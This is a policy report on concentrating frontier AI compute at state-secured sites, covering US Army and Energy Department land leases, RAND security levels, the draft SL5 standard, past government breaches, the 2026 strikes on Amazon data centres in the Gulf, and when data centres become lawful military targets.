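# Risks of concentrating frontier AI compute in state-secured facilities

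## What is state-secured frontier compute, and how much of it exists?

Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips that train and run the most capable AI models. A cluster is state-secured if it stands on land that a government guards, such as a military base or a national laboratory, regardless of who owns the chips. Supporters want to protect the clusters from theft and sabotage by rival states. Critics fear that the sites would become military targets, that losing one would disrupt too much at once, that governments would decide who may use the models, and that outsiders could no longer check the work. Most of the literature concerns the United States, where the Army and the Energy Department now offer land to private data-centre developers.

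A cluster of this kind fills a campus. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the sites through satellite images and permits, counts a group of buildings as one AI data centre if they hold AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings are usually less than 10 km apart. Epoch AI ranks data centres by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

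Training on such a cluster produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the training, which gives a rival state a reason to steal them. A rival may also have a reason to sabotage the site. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI progress could upset the balance of power between states, for instance by giving one of them a decisive military advantage, and that other states might interfere with AI development to prevent this. A thief wants to copy the weights unnoticed while the site keeps running, whereas a saboteur wants to stop the site and can cut its power or corrupt its software without touching the weights. Secrecy offers little protection against either, because frontier training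 needs many thousands of advanced chips, and a research group can find the buildings that house them using satellite images.

### Guarding, control and concentration

Moving frontier compute onto a military base combines three decisions that a government could make separately, though writers on the subject often treat the move as a single step.

Guarding means keeping intruders away from the chips. This may be done by the company's own staff, the state's forces, or both, with soldiers at the outer fence and the company responsible for buildings and networks. Control is authority over what the chips compute and who may use the resulting models. Ownership does not determine control, even among private firms. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 cluster and Anthropic as its user. Concentration is the share of a country's frontier compute at one site (physical)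 or under one authority (institutional), and the two can differ. A ministry that spread its chips over ten bases but approved every user itself would have low physical concentration and high institutional concentration.

A harm results from state guarding itself only if it would disappear when a private firm took over security. If a transformer fire stops a gigawatt campus, the country loses the same amount of computing whether soldiers or private contractors guard it, so the loss comes from physical concentration. A presidential order forbidding developers to serve some class of customer can apply to a company's own building as easily as to a leased plot on a military base, so its effects don't depend on who guards the site either.

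The three decisions influence one another, however. A state that guards a site decides who can enter, and it can add further conditions to a lease. Guards, hardened buildings and staff with security clearances also carry fixed costs, which probably favour a few large sites over many small ones. A programme that begins with guarding could therefore gradually lead to control or concentration. Evidence of this may appear in the contracts and the layout of the sites.

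Five arrangements recur in the proposals. The private variant usually assumes a fixed security standard, such as Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level on a scale that the research institute RAND published in 2024.

| Arrangement | Who guards | Who controls use | Concentration | Nearest case in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private site under a security standard | The company | The company | Whatever the company builds | Today's largest clusters, under their owners' security rules |
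| Private site on leased federal land | The state at the perimeter, the tenant inside | The tenant, within the lease terms | One landlord, possibly many sites and tenants | Fort Bliss and Dugway, both planned |
| Government-owned site with a contractor as operator | The state | A government agency | Depends on how many sites the agency builds | US national laboratories, for science and weapons work |
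| Several state sites with different operators | The state | Divided among operators, or held by one agency | Physically low, institutionally low or high | None for frontier AI |
| National project | The state | The government | Institutionally near total, physically open | None |

A national project is a single government-directed programme that takes over a country's frontier AI development. Barnett and Scher describe an American version in which the government races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. The Army's efforts so far are much more limited and roughly amount to renting out part of a firing range.

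### The US Army's leases

Section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the military departments lease land on their installations to private developers. Under this law, the installation is the landlord, not the customer (National Law Review, 2026).

The Army selected the first two developers in March 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the investment firm Carlyle won the right to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-centre company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah. The developers would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the data centres. Both selections were conditional, and a month later Army officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that they still had no definitive agreement with Carlyle. The officials hoped for about 100 MW of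 computing at Fort Bliss by late 2027 and expected the complex to need 3 gigawatts (GW) of electricity by 2029. The Army scheduled the first operations at Dugway for fiscal year 2029.

Carlyle, the tenant, would use most of the Fort Bliss capacity for its own business, and the military would control a smaller, more secure portion. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Army receives this dedicated share of computing in exchange for each lease.

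On 19 November 2026 the Army issued a broader request for proposals covering nine bases in nine states. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) lists them as Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Pine Bluff Arsenal and the Army depots at Blue Grass, Sierra and Tooele. Proposals are due on 18 January 2027. The initial lease runs for 25 years, whereas Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reported 50 years for Fort Bliss and Dugway.

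The Army requires bidders to offer a power station, with or without a data centre. The station must be able to start supplying the base within one hour of a grid failure and continue for at least 14 days. Developers provide this back-up power as part of their rent. The Army does not commit to buying electricity or computing, so each developer has to find its own customers. But it must approve any change of ownership, excludes a long list of foreign parties, and keeps the right to terminate the lease.

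For the optional data centre, the Army's first choice is a hardened, physically isolated campus that meets the intelligence agencies' construction standard for Top Secret work. Its second is a very large facility for AI and high-performance computing. A commercial cluster for training frontier models fits the second description better, and a developer that built for Top Secret work would probably look first to government agencies and their contractors for tenants. The request doesn't look like a plan to bring the leading AI companies onto Army bases, though it would allow one of them to locate there.

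Protection against foreign spies is one motive, but not obviously the main one. Fort Bliss's commander told reporters that the military has to protect its servers and that bases are a good place to do it. But the need for power and permission to build explains the form of the November request at least as well. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* assessed 31 candidate sites and found that nearly all lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data centre. National Law Review reports that solicitations in 2025 had mixed results, because developers were wary of federal leasing rules, environmental review and base security when private land was available. Local opposition has since made private land harder to use. Roughly three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area in an August poll cited in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*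 (Cook, 2026).

Escobar (2026), who represents El Paso in Congress, wrote to the Secretary of the Army in May that the plot proposed for the Fort Bliss project lay beside the base fence and near homes, and that the Army had not yet completed its anti-terrorism and force-protection assessments. The term "state-secured" therefore describes where the project would stand, not how well the Army would protect it.

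The Energy Department offers land in a similar way at its laboratory and former weapons sites. The NNSA (2026), its nuclear-weapons agency, has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate for a 1 GW data centre at Savannah River. Brookfield plans a 1.8 GW campus at the department's Paducah site, according to the Associated Press' *Energy Department to Turn Kentucky Uranium Plant into Data Center* (2026).

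### Planned capacity beside the private clusters

No frontier developer appears to train its leading models at a state-secured site. No public register shows which model was trained where, so this is an inference from two facts: the Army's data centres are not yet running, and the largest current and planned clusters in Epoch AI's ranking are all company sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that it covers 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites, and smaller facilities are harder to find. A modest classified cluster could therefore escape notice, though one large enough to train a leading model would be much harder to miss.

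The three largest operating sites are New Carlisle, Colossus 2 in Tennessee and OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas. Together they have about 2.8 GW of IT power. The first 100 MW at Fort Bliss would be roughly a tenth of New Carlisle's current power. It would be a smaller fraction of the largest site's power by the end of 2027, since the record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

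The 3 GW in the Army's full plan appears to cover the whole complex, including cooling, whereas Epoch AI counts only the computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes by default that a facility's peak draw is 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power. On that assumption, 3 GW would supply 2.1 to 2.5 GW of hardware. That is about the same as the largest private site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028. Dugway would add about 1 GW by fiscal year 2029, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Development Accelerates on Army Bases*. The five largest private plans total about 9.1 GW of IT power.

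Fort Bliss may not reach that size on schedule. Escobar wrote of a project approaching 2.5 GW, not 3, and the reported budget would cover even less. 李's *以土地换算力* ("land for computing power"), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times, gives an expected investment of about $2 billion for each of the two Army projects. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a capital cost of $6.4 billion for a 170 MW Chinese data centre. Two billion dollars might pay for the buildings of a first phase, but it would not come close to filling a multi-gigawatt campus with chips.

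Private companies originated the gigawatt campus, and they build it because more capacity at one site makes it easier to train more capable models. If all nine bases in the November request found developers, the resulting compute might well be more dispersed than what the private sector is building now. The plots are smaller than the one at Fort Bliss. The largest holding that TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* describes is 903 acres across three parcels at Fort Rucker. But all nine sites would have the same landlord, so the programme could disperse compute geographically and still bring more of it under one authority.

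### China

Much less is known about China. Its government uses a plan called "East Data, West Computing" to steer where computing gets built. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 hyperscale and large data centres there in 2023, one year into the plan. But companies own important clusters. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, the 170 MW site mentioned above, which has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 on about 18% of its power. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 351 MW in early 2028. Neither the location plan nor chip ownership shows how far the Chinese state guards such sites or decides who may use them, which a comparison with the American programme would need to establish.

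### Present programmes and a national project

The leases now under negotiation could lead to some of the feared harms. An enemy might hit commercial compute when striking a base, or strike the base because the compute is there. A power failure or an accident could take a large campus offline. The Army could use its position as landlord to pressure a tenant. Outsiders might see less than they would at a private site, where local planning authorities and courts have more power. But at the capacities the Army expects for 2027, each of these harms would affect only a small part of the country's frontier compute, and the leading developers could continue their work elsewhere.

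Other fears concern a national project, and no such project exists. One is exclusive access, meaning a small group's sole use of the most capable models. This requires control over the leading developers, which a lease on spare land does not give. Two other risks also depend on that control. A single authority's mistakes could affect every frontier model at once, and a government race to dominance could provoke a rival into sabotage. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high under a US national project and medium under light-touch regulation of private companies, which they considered close to the situation in May 2025. Their ratings are judgements based on argument rather than measurement, and both researchers favour an international halt to frontier AI.

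Someone who opposes the Fort Bliss lease because of what a national project might do therefore needs to explain how the lease would lead to such a project. The lease could make one easier, because a later government would have less to build before taking control if the chips, guards and lease conditions were already in place. But that government would still have to take over the developers, whose largest clusters are on company sites, and it could attempt that without owning the land under them.

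## How much security does a state site add?

The argument for moving frontier compute onto guarded land begins with the claim that AI companies underinvest in security. Nevo gives two economic reasons for this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. First, a company suffers only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model and saves it for a war, the company's peacetime profits stay the same. Second, the leading companies compete so closely that one falls behind if it spends heavily on security and the others don't. Nevo saw signs of underinvestment in the companies' published plans. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned only enough security to stop opportunistic professional hackers. OpenAI committed to no specific measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism more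 likely.

Harris and Harris (2025) make a stronger claim in *America's Superintelligence Project*. After a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former state hackers and special-forces operators, they concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. In their earlier research, insiders had told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights. These claims are hard to check because many of the sources are anonymous and they redacted parts of the published text. The public incidents they list include trade secrets taken from Google, phishing of OpenAI staff and a stolen Microsoft key, but no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of safety, though, since national-security experts told RAND (2024) that the vast majority of the well-resourced state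 attacks they knew of had never become public.

A government can counter such attacks in ways a company can't. Its intelligence agencies can learn of a planned theft by watching the thief, its vetting officers can consult files that private employers never see, and its soldiers can stop an armed raid. Harris and Harris also point out that Chinese agencies spy on American companies while American agencies don't, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does.

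Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised the idea of a government takeover in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had dismissed him, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. As Harris and Harris summarise the essay, he thought superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all tasks, could well arrive before the end of the decade. He expected the government to respond by locking down the laboratories or even nationalising their research.

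Nevo's plan is narrower. The Defense or Energy Department would start with small pilot sites that run finished models, then lead construction of full-scale sites at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. The Defense Department would protect the buildings, and the intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Every quarter, teams from the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break in, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. Facilities are one of five areas in the plan, along with hardware, software, staff and shared services such as the break-in exercises. Nevo expects that companies could directly use the tools developed in the other four areas.

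### The five levels

RAND defines each security level by the strongest kind of operation a system can probably withstand. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 holds against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 holds against most standard operations by the leading state services, which can mount more than 100 of them a year. SL5 is for the rare operation that one of the most capable services makes a top priority.

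To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, which the experts rated for feasibility. Their ratings differed most for attacks by the capable states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, so the requirements for those levels rest on less agreement than those for the lower levels. Ratings also differed widely for physical break-ins, supply-chain attacks and recruited insiders.

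The list suggests that a base could block the physical routes and still leave an attacker with many others. Seven of the 38 methods involve unauthorised physical access, ranging from a planted device to a military takeover, and one of those seven targets equipment at other locations. A wide perimeter also makes it harder to pick up the faint signals that computers emit. But a thief who uses a stolen password, an unpatched program, a bribed employee or a tampered component may never need to go near the building. These counts don't measure how likely each method is to succeed.

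Neither state nor private facilities have reached SL5. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5, and on the present path AI systems will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level. Nevo wrote that no existing facility, public or private, could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

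### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which draws on security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In March 2026 it published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Developers that begin now should be able to choose SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and have it working within six months.

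The most sensitive machines form "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers with direct access to the protected weights. They run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The wider network around them has no connection to the internet. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who defeats every other defence still can't remove a large file quickly. The draft doesn't set the limit, but at one megabit per second, two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days to transfer. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the results that legitimately have to leave the enclave.

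Each enclave must be in a single facility, and anything too large for the capped link must travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. These requirements would apply to both a private campus and a military base, so strong security could lead to physical concentration whether or not the state provides it.

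The draft adapts its building requirements from ICD 705, the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors and leave wireless devices outside, and nobody works alone. Shielding keeps radio signals inside the room, and the racks that process the weights have their own shielding that cuts signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Guards have at most 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, or five where sensitive material lies outside a locked container.

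A classified room at a government site doesn't necessarily meet ICD 705. According to the Security Industry Association (2026), the Director of National Intelligence issued a memorandum in January 2025 requiring every classified room in the United States to meet the standard by the end of 2028, so some presumably didn't meet it at the time.

Isolation on this scale also conflicts with selling AI services. The public cannot reach any part of the SL5 network, and Thiergart called it an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5. An Army tenant that served customers over the internet would have to keep the models those customers use outside the SL5 network, and the site's guards would not protect that connection.

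### State powers and state land

Some of the measures in these proposals require the government's help. Very few require its land.

| Measure | Who can supply it | Does it need government land? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of planned attacks | Intelligence agencies | No |
| Vetting with government records | The government, by contract or under a new law | No |
| Break-in exercises with secret state methods | Intelligence agencies and military hackers | No |
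| NSA-certified encryption devices | The government, for itself and its contractors | No |
| Defence against a military-style assault | The armed forces | Partly: troops on a base are closer |
| Shielded rooms, alarms and interlocking doors | Specialist builders | No |
| Air gaps and limits on outgoing data | The operator | No |
| Chips that shut out a compromised host computer | Chip makers, given years of notice | No |
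| Reliable detection of poisoned training data | Nobody yet | No |

Vetting is the clearest case for state powers. Thiergart and colleagues propose five clearance levels that companies would run themselves, with a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the form used for government clearances. They describe private vetting as inherently limited and leave open whether SL5 is possible without classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify that a facility meets the rules, and they ask whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation.

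The government could offer this help at a private site. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four arrangements for AI companies: binding government standards, conditions on federal purchasing, industry certification and voluntary cooperation. Binding standards scored highest for security but placed the greatest burden on industry. Under binding standards, government inspectors would visit the sites and independent government teams would test the defences. Even under voluntary cooperation, agencies could share intelligence and give companies access to official vetting and penetration testing. The scores are the researchers' judgements and don't cover state hosting, so the comparison can't show whether state hosting would do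 better than binding standards.

Who owns the land may still matter in practice. An agency can share a classified warning only with cleared people in approved rooms, and a base already has both. Officials might also be more willing to commit scarce specialists to a site they own. These reasons to expect better cooperation on a base seem plausible, but they are matters of habit and convenience, and a government that wanted to could provide the same cooperation elsewhere.

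State procedures may also fit AI companies badly. Thiergart argued that US clearances take too long for the industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens, including some the companies couldn't replace. She also thought that the strict separation of information in classified programmes would slow research too much and that few engineers would agree to move to the desert. The SL5 draft allows remote offices, for instance in San Francisco, if they meet all the data centre's requirements. If the engineers stay in the city, the Army could guard the chips while the company handles security for the people who work on the models.

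The staff know things worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies could protect the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A spy can learn some of these from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so a cap on outgoing data doesn't help. Against the most capable states, the researchers recommend isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and they think some of these measures might need government support. The case for a closed state site is stronger here, because a site more like wartime Los Alamos than a leased plot at Fort Bliss could keep the staff inside as well as the machines.

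Other weaknesses would come with the equipment and the training data. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to protect a model in memory, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attack. Chip makers have to design better protection into the chips before production, which takes years. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which China could use for surveillance or sabotage. A national project built from the same parts would inherit that risk. Training data can also carry hidden attacks, and the best current defences don't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker from planting them.

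### One project or several

A national project could also improve security by leaving a rival fewer places to steal from. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Other things being equal, it predicts that a single project would be more secure, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. The project would also have more money for security than any one of several competitors, and closer access to the government's best protection.

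They doubt that other things would be equal. A single Western project would give a rival more reason to attack, and to do so before the defences were ready. It might also prompt attempts to slow the project by other means, including force. Fewer projects would mean fewer security systems to get past, but the number of people and buildings that an intruder could exploit depends on total size. If the merged project grew much larger than the separate ones combined, it could offer more ways in. The government could instead protect several companies, or order them to protect themselves, and new technology could make strong security cheaper for all of them.

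Forethought concludes that the net effect of a single project on the theft of model weights is unclear and probably differs by attacker. Such a project would be more likely to keep weights from less capable groups than from China, which has the skill to defeat strong defences and would gain most from doing so. Forethought concedes that its scepticism about centralisation could be wrong if only a single project could achieve adequate security.

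Some critics think a single project would be more secure, because several projects are only as secure as the weakest. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and each extra project employs more people who might leak secrets. This argument is serious when the projects hold equally capable models, but weaker when the least secure developer is a year behind, since its weights are then worth much less to a rival. A merged project would also still have weak links, because it would have many offices and contractors. A binding minimum standard could raise the security of the weakest developer without a merger, if the government enforced it.

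The Army's leases would do little to reduce the number of targets, because competing developers that rent plots on federal land still have separate networks, staff and copies of their weights. The reduction comes from merging the projects, which is a form of institutional concentration, and a government could do that while leaving the chips on company land.

### The record of government secrecy

Much of the case for state hosting depends on governments keeping secrets better than companies do. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes several US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, as well as Google and Microsoft. Four American cases show in more detail what went wrong.

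Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. The Army had fenced the site, posted guards and censored the mail. In 1945 Fuchs met a Soviet courier in nearby Santa Fe and gave him a description of the plutonium bomb. The failure was in vetting, as British officials had cleared Fuchs despite signs of his communist sympathies and the Americans relied on their judgement. Guards could keep strangers out, but Fuchs was allowed in and carried much of what he gave away in his head.

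In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then held the government's background-check records, disclosed that intruders had taken the files of about 21.5 million people. American officials suspected China. The agency had been slow to require a second proof of identity, and the intruders got in with a contractor's stolen login. Because they worked remotely, physical security around the site would not have stopped them. The stolen files included SF-86 forms, on which applicants list their debts, foreign contacts and past drug use. Government vetting of AI researchers could help catch disloyal ones, but it would also create records that a rival could steal and use to find and pressure the others.

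The CIA lost a large archive of its hacking tools in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing it in 2017 under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer with a security clearance, took the archive while working in an agency building. The site's perimeter offered no protection against him because he was authorized to enter. An internal review found that employees had shared administrator passwords, that the agency had not properly separated its most sensitive tools, and that it had no effective controls on removable storage. The SL5 draft contains rules against these faults, including two-person approval for sensitive operations and hardware limits on outgoing data, and a company could adopt all of them.

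In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that organisations ran themselves. The victims included the NNSA, the nuclear-weapons agency. The Energy Department said the attack had affected very few of its systems, partly because it widely used Microsoft's cloud service, which didn't have the flaws. Press reports mentioned no known loss of classified information. Fences around the weapons sites offered no protection against a fault in commercial software, though keeping classified work on separate networks probably limited what the attackers could reach.

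Four well-known failures aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, because governments rarely publicise the secrets they have kept. Government agencies also attract more capable attackers than most companies do. No outsider got past the guards in any of the four cases, perhaps partly because the guards were good enough to make attackers choose another route. The routes they used were trusted employees and remote logins, and frontier developers have many of both.

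### Supported and assumed gains

The best-supported benefit of a state site is protection against physical attack. A base can keep vehicles, listening equipment and armed intruders at a distance, and its troops can reach the site quickly. The amount of protection depends on where the tenant's plot is. The Army would have little room to keep anyone away from a plot beside the outer fence at Fort Bliss.

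The claim that companies need state help with vetting, intelligence and realistic testing is also well supported. Security staff from leading AI companies contributed to the SL5 draft, which includes the statement that private vetting may not be enough. That statement is somewhat more credible because companies have an interest in showing that they can manage alone. A government could provide this help without moving any chips to a state site.

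The larger claim, that hosting would reduce the overall risk of theft, depends on three assumptions. The agencies would have to protect a commercial tenant as well as they protect their own programmes, and better than they protected the CIA's tools. Someone would have to replace or check the suspect components. The added security would also have to outweigh any increase in a rival's efforts. No public test appears to have set the same attackers against a state site and a private one built to the same standard. Nevo's pilot sites and quarterly break-in exercises could provide that comparison before the government spent tens of billions of dollars on full-scale construction.

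## Does a state site make frontier compute a likelier military target?

Moving frontier chips to a military base could put them in more danger, even with soldiers and fences protecting them better, if the move gave an enemy more reason to attack. An attacker weighs the target's military value, how easily it can hit the target without killing civilians, how the victim would retaliate, and whether the defences would hold. State hosting affects all four, making an attack more likely in some ways and less likely in others.

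Until 2026 there was almost no experience from which to judge whether a state site makes frontier compute a likelier military target. That year Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centres.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with hundreds of drones and missiles launched at neighbouring states. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" both sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain.

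The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate data centres with their own power, networking and cooling, so that customers can carry on if one fails. Iran hit two of the three Emirati zones at once, and one of the Bahraini zones had a long power cut. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services, including the basic ones for renting servers, storing files and running databases. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The Emirati sites were still not working normally ten days later. In September, according to Mint's *Decoded*, AWS said that it could not restore data held only at two of the damaged facilities, although most customers had resumed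 work elsewhere from backups.

Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked to identify the data centres' role in the enemy's military and intelligence work, though bombing a building seems unlikely to reveal that. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the Emirati sites, because its drones were accurate enough to hit such a large building. But it considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used them. It suggests that Iran instead wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, hurt technology companies that support the US stock market, and make ordinary people feel the war.

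Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to damage the data centre in Bahrain. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the site, whereas RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a strike nearby. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was meant for something else. A government at war has some reason to present an accident as a success, so the Fars claim doesn't establish that the damage was intentional.

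Later attacks in Bahrain make it easier to believe that Amazon was an intended target. An Iranian strike reportedly damaged an Amazon facility there in April, one day after the Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies by name, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In July, Tom's Hardware reported that Iran claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. The stated reason was retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear plant under construction, which was unrelated to what the servers were computing.

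Other states have also attacked data centres. According to the digital-rights organisation SMEX, American and Israeli forces reportedly hit at least two in Tehran, including one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Interfax-Ukraine reported that a Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. The centres housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace.

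Private ownership did not protect Amazon, MiroHost or Yandex. The attackers cited military use, real or alleged, more often than land ownership to justify their attacks. Iran cited it in March, and Russia's defence ministry claimed that the Ukrainian data centres processed military intelligence, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency. These justifications are self-serving, and Iran's July claim shows that an attacker may not need one.

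The strikes don't show that a base would have been safer. Iran also attacked American military bases in the region, so a commercial cluster on one of them would have been inside a target Iran was already trying to hit.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Many armies use the law of armed conflict to decide what to target, though armies sometimes ignore it. Its main test is in Article 52(2) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which nobody may attack. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but the definition still binds them because states accept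 it as customary law.

Unlike a tank, a warehouse or power plant is not a military objective by nature. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that such a building normally becomes one only through its use, meaning what it does now, or its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. An attacker needs reliable evidence of that intention, so the fact that an army could take over a data centre is not enough to make it a military objective.

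Most of a frontier cluster's possible links to war don't meet this test. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon doesn't make every Amazon building a target, because the building itself has to serve the military. Just Security adds that a site doesn't qualify just because it trained a model that the armed forces later adopted. The site must be in military use at the time of the attack, or the military must plan to use it. A cluster would qualify if it were running the model for intelligence analysts or training its next military version.

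The US government reads the definition broadly enough to include objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. Most states and legal scholars reject this reading because it could make almost any productive business a target. A rival that adopted it might argue that a large AI company finances the American war effort, and the United States would find it hard to object.

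A data centre on a base doesn't automatically become a military objective, because the law applies to each structure separately. Lawyers disagree about how to treat civilian buildings inside a base when an attacker aims at the whole area. But if the tenant's building at Fort Bliss served only ordinary customers, it would in principle remain a civilian object, though the details of the Army's plans could remove that protection.

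If the Army's share of the computing at Fort Bliss were in the same building as the tenant's servers, the whole building would be a military objective under the majority view. The United States and Israel also hold that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it, and must call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. The Army could avoid the problem by putting its share in a separate building.

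Power supply creates a second link, because under the November request a developer's power station would also back up the base. According to Just Security, a power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if civilians use nearly all its electricity. An enemy could therefore have a lawful reason to bomb the station, and a commercial cluster that relied on it would lose power even if its own buildings were not hit.

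Placing compute on a military base also makes it easier to assume military use. Commanders must presume that a building is civilian when in doubt. But the Pentagon requires its cloud contractors to keep its data inside the United States or on American military premises, unless an official authorises otherwise. An attacker looking abroad would therefore expect to find such data on an American base before anywhere else. The rule doesn't help an attacker single out bases within the United States, because private sites there satisfy it too.

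Article 58 of the same treaty requires a defending state, as far as feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The United States accepts a similar duty under customary law. Just Security describes several ways to comply when using data centres. South Korea built a separate defence data centre, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 didn't affect civilian services. An army that has to rent commercial capacity can use isolated modules, or at least avoid sites that hold banking or medical data. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether the duty requires full physical separation.

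Placing a commercial data centre on a base brings a civilian object closer to military ones, the reverse of what the duty requires. A lease probably wouldn't break the rule, though, because the duty extends only to what is "feasible", and an army may weigh military needs in judging that. An isolated campus for Top Secret work, the Army's first choice in the November request, fits the duty better than a commercial campus with a military share. A government that moved its own computing from commercial clouds to an isolated campus would make the remaining commercial sites less attractive as lawful targets.

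### How a base changes the attacker's decision

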